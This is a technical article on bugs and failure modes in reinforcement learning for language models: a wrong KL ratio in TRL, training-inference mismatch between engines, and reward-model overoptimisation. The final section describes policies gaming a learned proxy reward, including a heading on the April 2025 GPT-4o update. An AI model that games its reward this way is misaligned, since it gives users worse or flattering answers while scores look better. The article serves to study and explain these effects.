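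TRL also offers a ratio of a different kind. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced a variant of GRPO, known as GSPO, that assigns one ratio to a whole answer. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the research methods that TRL supports, defines it for an answer of $T$ tokens as

$$s = (\rho_1\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_T)^{1/T}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The exponent keeps it from exploding, so the answer with 1,000 token ratios of 1.01 gets a ratio of 1.01. Using one ratio per answer is reasonable for the part of the objective that contains the reward, because the reward also applies to the whole answer. But choosing this option also wrongly changed the KL correction.

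For example, the three tokens of an answer might have ratios of 4, 1 and 0.25, and K3 values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ratios are exaggerated to make the difference easy to see.

| Ratio applied to the KL estimates | Factors for the three tokens | Average estimate | Penalty at $\beta$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.00033 |
| One per token, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 4, 1, 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.00111 |
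| Geometric mean of the answer | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.00033 |
| Arithmetic mean of the answer | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 0.58 | 0.00058 |

The geometric mean of 4, 1 and 0.25 is 1, so in this example the faulty version applies no correction, even to the token that should have been weighted by 4.

The substituted quantity is probably a geometric mean, not the arithmetic mean Bajaj describes. Hugging Face defines TRL's sequence-level ratio as a geometric mean, and EasyDeL, another training library with the same option, computes it by averaging the logarithms of the token ratios and exponentiating the result. Bajaj also puts the reference policy in the denominator of the per-token ratio, where *DeepSeek-V3.2* has the old policy. Her version would reweight the tokens as if the reference policy had produced them. Neither error affects her main point, that one number per answer replaced one number per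 token, but using her formula to fix the code would introduce a new bug.

EasyDeL's code also suggests why a substitution like this doesn't crash. The code computes one number per answer and gives the result an extra dimension of length one. Numerical libraries automatically stretch such an array when they multiply it by a larger one, so the per-answer ratios combine with a table of per-token values without an error.

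### Why the loss and reward looked normal

The table uses a KL weight of 0.001, which Hugging Face suggests for DeepSeek's correction and which comes from an earlier DeepSeek model. At that weight, the right and wrong penalties differ by less than 0.001. A change in the lengths of the good and bad answers alone can move the loss of a GRPO run by hundreds of times as much. The reward in this setup doesn't include the penalty, so the fault could affect mean reward only by changing the model's behavior.

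With one update per batch, TRL's default, every ratio is 1, so all four rows of the table give the same penalty and the loss contains no trace of the fault. The gradients still differ, provided that the program differentiates the ratio along with the rest, as DeepSeek's correction requires. With a ratio for each token, the factor on token $t$ is

$$D_t + 1 - u_t = -\log u_t$$

With one ratio for the whole answer, the factor becomes

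$$\bar D + 1 - u_t$$

where $\bar D$ is the average of the K3 values in the answer. Suppose the current policy has made all three tokens in the example more likely than they were under the reference, so that $u$ is about 0.20, 0.62 and 0.62. The correct factors are 1.60, 0.48 and 0.48, and the faulty ones are 1.13, 0.72 and 0.72. Both sets add up to 2.56. The faulty program applies the same total pressure but shifts some of it from the token that has drifted furthest to the two that have drifted less.

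This is easy to overlook because, according to Hugging Face's guide, the sequence-level option has an effect only when the samples come from a slightly older policy. That is true of the reward term, where all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, but not of a KL term multiplied by the same ratio, because the K3 values differ from token to token.

### Which runs the fault could have affected

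The error affected only runs with the KL correction switched on, a KL weight above zero, and one ratio per answer. None of these settings was the default in Hugging Face's June 2026 documentation, when version 1.6.0 was current. By August, with version 1.10.0, the correction was on by default, so users had to change only the other two settings to be affected.

Users who copied a published recipe would usually have avoided the problem, because the wrong ratio has no effect when the KL weight is zero. Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO sets the weight to zero, and its recipe for a later variant that also uses one ratio per answer leaves it at the default, which is also zero. Swift's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)*, the equivalent page for another training library, sets it to zero as well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results in domains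 such as mathematics.

Bajaj acknowledges that the number of affected runs is unknown. She writes that in those runs the loss fell normally, rewards improved as expected and benchmark scores looked plausible, but she identifies no such run and gives no measured curve. The arithmetic makes her description of the loss credible, and the case is good evidence that a wrong gradient can go unnoticed in a popular library. It is much weaker evidence that this error made any model worse, and at a KL weight of 0.001 the harm may have been slight. Measuring the harm would require training the same model twice from the same starting point, with and without the fix, and comparing the results on an independent test.

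### Differential tests and shared errors

A differential test runs two implementations on the same input and compares the results. For this fault, the second implementation can calculate KL divergence exactly from its definition. The two-token vocabulary used above allows only four two-token answers, so a test can cover them all and weight each by its probability under the old policy. The correct code gives an average estimate of 0.193 per token, which equals the true divergence, while code that uses the geometric mean gives 0.232.

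The faulty code passes a test with one-token answers, because the geometric mean then equals that token's ratio. It also passes if the current and old policies are equal and the test compares only the values of the penalty. A useful test needs at least two tokens with unequal ratios in the same answer, or it must compare gradients. The per-token audit that Bajaj lists in her summary table could be equally simple. It would log the factors that multiply the KL estimates during training and check that they vary within an answer whenever the token ratios do. Bajaj classes this library bug as structural, but either check would have caught it.

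A comparison between libraries exposed a different fault a few months earlier. A pull request to Liger-Kernel (2026), which provides faster versions of common training computations, explains that TRL multiplies its loss by an additional ratio when separate software generates the answers. Liger-Kernel's GRPO loss had no input for that ratio, so the gradient norm was about 100 times larger than when TRL computed the loss itself. Because a gradient norm has no universally correct size, the Liger-Kernel value might have seemed acceptable without TRL's value on the same task for comparison.

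The proposed repair added the missing input and applied the ratio after the clipped reward term but before the KL penalty, to match TRL's behavior. That is a sensible goal for a drop-in replacement, but it makes TRL the standard of correctness. If TRL has a bug and another library copies it, a differential test between them will pass. The test can also lead a developer to break correct code. Suppose one library correctly computes a ratio per token, while a more popular one wrongly computes a ratio per answer. The test shows only that they disagree, and a developer who trusts the more popular library will change the correct one to match it.

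Tests within a single library can share errors in the same way. Developers often check a fast implementation against a slow, readable one. If the same person writes both from the same misreading of a formula, the comparison can catch mistakes made in speeding up the code but will miss the misreading. The exact calculation over four answers avoids this because it starts from the two probability distributions and the definition of the divergence, and uses neither K3 nor an importance-sampling ratio.

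The contributor found the TRL fault by checking the code against a published formula, but this method can't reveal an error in the formula itself. The original GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* used K3 without the importance-sampling ratio, so before DeepSeek published its correction, even code that followed the formula exactly computed a biased KL gradient.

### The averaging error in gradient accumulation

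An earlier error also came from averaging at the wrong level. A training batch is often too large for a processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the weights. This technique, gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

Suppose micro-batch $j$ has $n_j$ tokens, whose losses add up to $\ell_j$. The loss per token over all $m$ micro-batches is

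$$L = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_m}{n_1 + \dots + n_m}$$

In late 2024, developers reported that widely used training software computed the average within each micro-batch and then averaged the results:

$$L' = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{\ell_m}{n_m}\right)$$

The two formulas agree if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, but texts vary in length. If one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2, the correct loss is 1,900/1,000 = 1.9, but the second formula gives 1.5. It also gives each token in the short micro-batch nine times as much influence on the weights as a token in the long one. Both values are ordinary for a loss, and the loss can fall steadily under either formula.

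The fix is to count the tokens in all the micro-batches first and divide each sum $\ell_j$ by that total. To test it, the developer can process the same texts once as a whole batch and once in micro-batches, with the random parts of training switched off, and check that the gradients match up to rounding. As with the KL ratio, the wrong formula can pass this test if the inputs are poorly chosen, which happens here if the developer pads or cuts all the texts to one length and counts every position.

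The same arithmetic can also be a documented choice. Hugging Face warns in its guide to a GRPO recipe with token-averaged loss that the average is taken over each micro-batch separately, not over the whole accumulated batch. Users who read the warning can keep their micro-batches similar in length, or avoid accumulation if they have enough memory.

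## Generation and training software that disagree about the same model

Correcting the code fixes a fault like the wrong KL ratio in TRL, but reinforcement learning can go wrong in a similar way even when the code has no bug. Most systems run two programs on the same weights. A generation engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the answers, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes gradients from them. Both engines can implement the model correctly and still assign different probabilities to the same token, a problem known as training-inference mismatch.

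Developers tolerate using separate programs for generation and training because generation is slow. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took about 70% of the training time for a model with 32 billion weights. A slower engine that matched the training software exactly would lengthen the part of the run that already takes the most time.

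### Why identical weights give different probabilities

As in distributed training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding 0.008 once gives 1.01. The two engines add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the small programs that carry out steps such as matrix multiplication on the processor. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), even a single kernel can change its order depending on how many answers it handles at once.

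Using different number formats for generation and training widens the gap. Engineers often speed up generation by using FP8, an 8-bit format, while the training engine keeps the more precise BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that this combination caused larger disagreements in larger mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, so the token passes through different weights.

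*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the generation and training engines disagreed about the same model. In an ordinary model, the disagreements stayed close to zero, as expected from BF16 rounding. A mixture-of-experts model had similar small disagreements but also some extreme ones, which became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

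An engine can also report a probability other than the one it used for sampling. For example, it may discard unlikely tokens before sampling but report probabilities calculated with those tokens included. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several such errors, including one in which converting the answer to text and back produces a different sequence of tokens. Developers can remove these errors completely by passing on the original tokens and the true sampling probabilities, but rounding differences remain.

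Most tokens show almost no difference between the two engines. In one sentence from the model Qwen3-8B, they nearly matched on most words, but after "The problem states", the generation engine ranked "that" first, while the training engine gave the highest probability, about 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, raises the log-probability of each sampled answer $y$ in proportion to its advantage $A$. Let $p$ be the training engine's distribution over answers and $q$ the generation engine's, under the same weights. The intended gradient $g$ and the actual one $g'$ are

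$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big], \qquad g' = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big]$$

Training is on-policy if the samples come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from another policy. The developer has copied the latest weights into both the generation and training engines and expects on-policy training, but the samples come from the generation engine's policy, $q$, so the training is off-policy.

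Suppose the training engine's distribution $p$ gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the generation engine's distribution $q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, a gap exaggerated for clarity. If both tokens earn an advantage of 1, neither is better than the other, and the average update should be zero. It would be zero if tokens were sampled from $p$, because the pushes toward A and B would cancel. But they are sampled from $q$, so A appears too often, and the average push on A's score before normalization is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Training therefore moves $p$ toward the generation engine's probabilities where advantages are positive on average, and away from them where advantages are negative on average.

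Yao, Liu and colleagues described this problem in August 2025. They found tokens to which one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. They first suspected vLLM and changed it to report its true sampling probabilities and to calculate its last layer more precisely. This helped, but the gap remained. They later found that the largest gap grew with the length of the answer and with the difference in how the two engines divided the model among processors.

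The harm varied widely. Correcting for the mismatch improved training of the 32-billion-weight model but made no consistent difference to a 1.5-billion-weight model, where the mismatch was small. The mismatch may be negligible on simple arithmetic problems.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered a much more visible version of this problem while training a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools. Four GRPO runs learned stably at first, then failed with exploding gradient norms. The usual remedies did not help. Even the runs with one update per batch failed, which led them to suspect the software rather than the algorithm.

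### VeXact: the same training without the mismatch

A training run can collapse for many reasons, including a bad learning rate or a faulty reward, so these early reports could not establish how much the mismatch mattered. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the mismatch's effect with VeXact, a generation engine whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP training engine bit for bit. The two engines share model code and kernels, and the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The researchers ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM.

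The first experiments used REINFORCE, which updates the weights once per batch and does no clipping that might hide the effect. With vLLM, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. The failure was easy to see because the vLLM run's loss and gradient norm became abnormal along with its reward.

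The signals were less consistent under GRPO. Its importance-sampling ratio requires each token's probability under the old policy. The training engine can recompute this probability, or the generation engine can pass along the value it used for sampling. Both methods failed on a 1.7-billion-weight model, while the run with VeXact held a training reward of about 0.93.

With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610 and was near zero after step 1,665. The gradient norm spiked only after the early decline. The KL estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps because they compared the current policy with the old one using only the training engine's probabilities, and so could not reflect a gap between the engines.

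The recomputed ratios still showed a pattern when the researchers subtracted the constant part of the loss and separated tokens by the sign of their advantage. The two groups diverged, and tokens with negative advantages shifted more. Averaging over all tokens had hidden this skew.

When training used the probabilities passed from the generation engine, the reward dropped to about 0.4 and did not collapse further. The KL estimates rose noticeably because the ratio now included the generation engine's value, but the loss showed no comparable anomaly. The researchers attribute the decline to the update, which still follows the training engine's gradient. A change that makes a good token more likely in the training engine may make it less likely in the generation engine.

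To test this, they ran 10 training steps on grade-school mathematics problems, then checked whether each token's log-probability had moved in the direction of its advantage. With vLLM, 17.3% of tokens had moved the wrong way, while none had with VeXact. The test supports the proposed mechanism, but it is too short to show that these wrong movements caused the decline over hundreds of steps.

Training reward fell in all of these runs, so the failures were not strictly silent, but the drop did not reveal its cause. Without the VeXact run for comparison, a reward that settles at 0.4 could mean that the problems are hard or the settings are poor. The GRPO result held for two more random seeds and for a small Llama model, but nearly all the evidence concerns mathematics.

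Directly comparing the engines' probabilities would have exposed the gap in the first batch. With recomputation, the system already has both probabilities for every sampled token. Swift can log the differences without changing training, so the blindness is incidental in Bajaj's terms.

### Truncated importance sampling and rejection

If both probabilities are available, importance sampling can in principle correct the gap. For a sampled token $t$, the weight is

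$$w_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are its probabilities in the training and generation engines under the old weights. This is separate from the GRPO ratio, which measures how far the policy has moved since it produced the sample.

An exact weight can be enormous when the engines disagree sharply. Truncated importance sampling, the method that Yao and colleagues proposed for this problem, multiplies the token's loss by $\min(w_t, C)$, where $C$ is a fixed cap. Masking instead sets the weight to zero when it exceeds $C$. In the example with tokens A and B, a cap of 2 gives these results:

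| Correction | Weight on A | Weight on B | Effective frequency of B (correct: 0.4) | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exact weight | 0.67 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Masking above 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The exact weight removes the bias but makes the gradient noisy, because a rare token occasionally counts four times. Truncation leaves some bias but makes the gradient much less noisy. Masking reduces the noise further, but the model learns nothing from B.

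As with DeepSeek's KL correction, a separate weight for each token leaves a bias from the preceding text. Li and Liu (2025) show that this bias can grow with the square of the answer's length, $T$. Multiplying the weights of all the tokens removes it:

$$W = w_1\,w_2\cdots w_T$$

The variance of this product can grow exponentially, as $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ is the largest variance of a single token's weight. Li and Liu therefore favor truncating $W$ when the gap is large and has many sources.

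Rejection sampling discards a whole answer when its tokens disagree too much. The version in the VeXact experiments applies the K3 formula to the weights and keeps the answer only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t - 1 - \log w_t) \le \tau$$

with $\tau = 0.001$. A sum over thousands of tokens would usually exceed such a small limit, so the threshold probably applies to the average per token.

Rejection worked better with $w_t$ than with the ratio of the current policy to the generation engine, which also reflects intended updates to the policy. Combining rejection with truncation at 2 came closest to the VeXact run. This is good evidence that a correction can work without exact matching, but the researchers could judge its quality only because they had VeXact's curve for comparison. Most teams have to choose $C$ and $\tau$ by trial and error.

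Yao and colleagues also compared several corrections, using a small model and arithmetic problems, and only truncated importance sampling worked consistently. Exact importance weights amplified the noise until training became unstable. Clipping the whole ratio of the current policy's token probability to the generation engine's also failed, because a token could be clipped before the policy had changed at all.

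A fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu and colleagues express the weight as

$$w_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines' log-odds for the token. If $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ is 3, a token with $p_t = 0.1$ gets a weight of 2.8, but one with $p_t = 0.9$ gets 1.2. A cap of 2 would truncate only the uncertain token, although the engines disagree equally about both. The researchers instead use the cap $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$, with a constant $\lambda$, which tightens as confidence rises. This gave the best average accuracy of the methods they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

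In the first version, the cap for tokens predicted with very high confidence was narrower than the precision at which the software stored log-probabilities, so it truncated rounding errors in the stored numbers. Average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%. Setting a minimum value for $1-p_t$ solved the problem.

### A correction that suppresses learning

Whole-answer weights can fail even when the engines agree closely. Suppose that the generation engine's log-probability for each sampled token is 0.0001 higher on average than the training engine's. Over an answer of 9,000 tokens, the difference adds up to 0.9, and the weight is

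$$W = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$$

The gap has this sign because the generation engine tends to sample tokens to which it assigns high probability. Its log-probabilities for those tokens are therefore higher on average than the training engine's, by exactly the KL divergence between the engines. The exact weights still average 1, because a few answers have very large weights that offset all the small ones. Truncation reduces only those large weights.

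A gap of 0.0001 is also optimistic. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured a gap of 0.0008 per token for unmodified vLLM in BF16 while training one model to imitate another. The table shows how each gap would affect 9,000-token answers, assuming that the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed.

| Average gap per token | Median weight | Average exact weight | Average weight after truncation at 2 |
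|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.08 |

With plain gradient descent, an average weight of 0.08 makes updates much smaller than the developer intended. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor but not differences in weight between answers. With a gap of 0.0001, a typical answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.90 and one of 9,000 tokens has a weight of 0.41, so the correction favors short answers.

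On a dashboard, this looks like calm training. The loss and gradient norm are small, and the reward may rise slowly. The best check is the average weight, which according to Swift should be 1.0. Swift also logs the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(W/\mathbb{E}[W])^2\big]}$$

The effective sample size is 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches zero when a few dominate. It can't replace the average weight, because its formula divides each weight by the mean. If every answer had a weight of 0.41, the effective sample size would still be 1.

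The ratio missing from Liger-Kernel had the opposite effect. It made the gradient norm about 100 times larger, which was easy to notice. The project merged the fix, *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026), on February 9, 2026. In the accompanying test, a ratio of 0.01 reduced the gradient norm from 0.105 to 0.00105, as it should. TRL also needed a change because it calculated the ratio but never passed it to Liger-Kernel.

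If the missing ratio explains most of the 100-fold discrepancy in gradient norm, the ratio must have averaged about 0.01 in the affected runs, far below the ideal of 1.0. At a gap of 0.0008 per token, a whole-answer weight typically falls that low after about 5,800 tokens. The larger gradient may therefore have been closer to the right size, and TRL's correction may have been suppressing learning. The pull request doesn't examine this possibility, which is easy to miss because few people investigate a small gradient norm.

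### Competing remedies

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the mismatch, correct for it or train in a way that tolerates it. Exact matching has the strongest evidence, because the VeXact experiments compare it directly with ordinary generation. But its kernels run somewhat slower because they keep the order of summation fixed, and engineers have to maintain the match whenever either engine changes. An easier, partial fix is to use the same number format in both engines. LMSYS found that using FP8 for both generation and training removed the part of the mismatch due to quantization.

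Higher precision also reduces the gap. FP16 rounds about eight times more finely than BF16, and the VeXact paper cites two groups that found FP16 more stable for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that higher precision is not enough, because changing precision did not prevent collapse in its experiments.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is partly an optimization problem. In a run on a model with 4 billion weights, the gap between the engines surged around step 300, as accuracy collapsed. Except for token-level truncation, the importance-sampling corrections they tried only delayed the collapse and made it more complete. Reducing the learning rate tenfold kept the mismatch small, which would be surprising if a fixed amount of rounding error were the only cause.

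A low learning rate slows the whole run, so they looked for an early sign of when to reduce it. Average answer length tripled within a few steps at around step 100, long before the collapse. Their schedule waits about 1.8 times as long as this surge took to appear, then halves the learning rate at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its initial value. This stabilized two models, but the factor of 1.8 came from experiments on the same model family. Longer answers can also mean that a model is learning to reason at greater length, so the rule may slow a healthy run.

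Li, Zhou and Lan question whether the numerical gap itself grows. They separated the mismatch into two parts by recalculating each token's probability in the training engine with the generation engine's weights. One part comes from differences in the engines' arithmetic, and the other comes from policy lag, which arises when the generation engine keeps using old weights while training continues. With FP8 generation, the numerical part stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the part from policy lag grew a hundredfold in other runs. But these runs lasted only 40 steps, so the numerical gap may still grow later in training. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues studied came at around step 300.

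The same experiments show that the right correction depends on the source of the mismatch. One method, score centering, subtracts the average push that the generation engine's sampling would give if all tokens had the same advantage, such as the 0.3 in the example with A and B. With FP8 generation, score centering reached 46.5% accuracy on an arithmetic game, as high as training without a mismatch, while uncorrected training reached 26.4%. When the generation engine kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, score centering alone reached 12.2%, and adding importance weights raised this to 32.0%.

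The FP8 runs also show that a large gap is not necessarily harmful. The gap added up to 8.9 over long answers, which would give a whole-answer weight of about 0.0001, yet after score centering the remaining bias was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. Conversely, with old weights, Li and colleagues observed collapses that did not show up in the KL divergence between the engines when it was measured on the generation engine's own text. Effective sample size was a better warning in that setting. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size of its importance weights fell below one half.

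All of these remedies try to make the training engine's policy improve reliably. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that this is the wrong target, because users receive answers from the generation engine. Let $J$ be average reward, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the policies in the training and generation engines after update $k$. The improvement that matters is

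$$J(q_{k+1}) - J(q_k) = \big[J(q_{k+1}) - J(p_{k+1})\big] + \big[J(p_{k+1}) - J(q_k)\big]$$

Truncated importance sampling addresses the bracket on the right, which compares the updated training policy with the policy that produced the samples, but it can't ensure that the generation engine reproduces the gain. The researchers therefore copy each update to the generation engine, sample answers to validation questions, and estimate the bracket on the left. If the estimate is too negative, they restore the previous weights.

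With FP8 generation and a 4-billion-weight model, this method averaged 66.71% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.42% for standard GRPO and 65.66% for learning-rate decay. The accuracy gain is modest, but the run stayed stable to the end, while the other two later deteriorated. A run that undid 67.0% of its updates at random still collapsed, while one that used the estimate to choose which updates to undo, and undid 53.5% of them, did not.

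The estimate requires extra generation after every update, and generation is already the slowest part of training. Liang and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees improvement. The estimate also covers only the engine and number format used during training. If a company serves the finished model with different software, its users receive answers from a third policy, which neither the training reward nor this check has measured.

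## A reward learned from human approval: overoptimisation and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

The remedies for training-inference mismatch all try to make reward rise reliably, which helps only if a higher reward means a better answer. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, it usually does. But no program can mark a chat assistant's advice, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

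$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A mean reward of 2 is therefore meaningless by itself, and developers watch whether the mean is rising. It can keep rising while the answers get worse, a failure called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens.

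### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring the effect would have taken a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model in place of people. This gold reward model had 6 billion weights and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair always counted as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. In the main experiment, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

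They optimized in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ selection, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a question and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top choice from 100 answers was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Individual questions follow the average trend only loosely, and the top choice from 30,000 answers, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

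### Where the gold reward peaks

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point. They used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence follows directly from the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The average gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed a different curve for each method:

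$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it turns down. A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ selection this gives

$$a - 2b\,d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

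One figure caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Past the peak, best-of-$n$ selection loses its entire gain at twice the distance $d^*$, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times $d^*$.

Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy score well, but it grew roughly in proportion to $d$. The table shows best-of-$n$ selection with invented constants, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, and a proxy score equal to $d$.

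| Answers per question, $n$ | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score | Gold gained per unit of proxy since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| 1,408 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | −0.3 |

The gold score peaks at 147 answers, in the third row, but a developer who sees only the first three columns has no reason to stop there. The proxy score is rising exactly as fast at that point as before and after. The KL divergence doesn't show where the peak is either. In the reinforcement learning runs it grew with training, and the divergence at which the gold score peaked depended on the proxy and the method.

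The researchers chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less secure. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so, as the paper acknowledges, it can't be right near the start of training.

Random error in the proxy would not produce a peak. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. An answer with a proxy score of $s$ then has an expected gold score of

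$$s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A decline requires a different kind of error, which Gao and colleagues suspect comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favoring length even when extra length no longer helps.

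Larger proxies reduced $b$, which helps considerably in reinforcement learning because $b$ is in the exponent. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given distance from the initial policy, it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

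### Later evidence on the curves

The decline also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the preference data itself, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. In the same study, correcting for answer length, a suspected cause, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

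Collecting more human comparisons raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The largest achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the data did not distinguish this formula from a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly. The researchers tested best-of-$n$ selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or use human preferences.

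Fresh comparisons may help more than a larger initial set. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times on answers from the current policy, and each round covers a distance of $d/k$, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives a final gold score of

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The benefit grows only as $\log k$, so later rounds add little. Repeated retraining also slowed overoptimization with diminishing returns in an experiment described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

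Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. Wang and colleagues call it inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reads the same underlying study more narrowly and says that, depending on the conditions, quality may also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If the proxy is wrong by the same amount on every answer, it still ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm.

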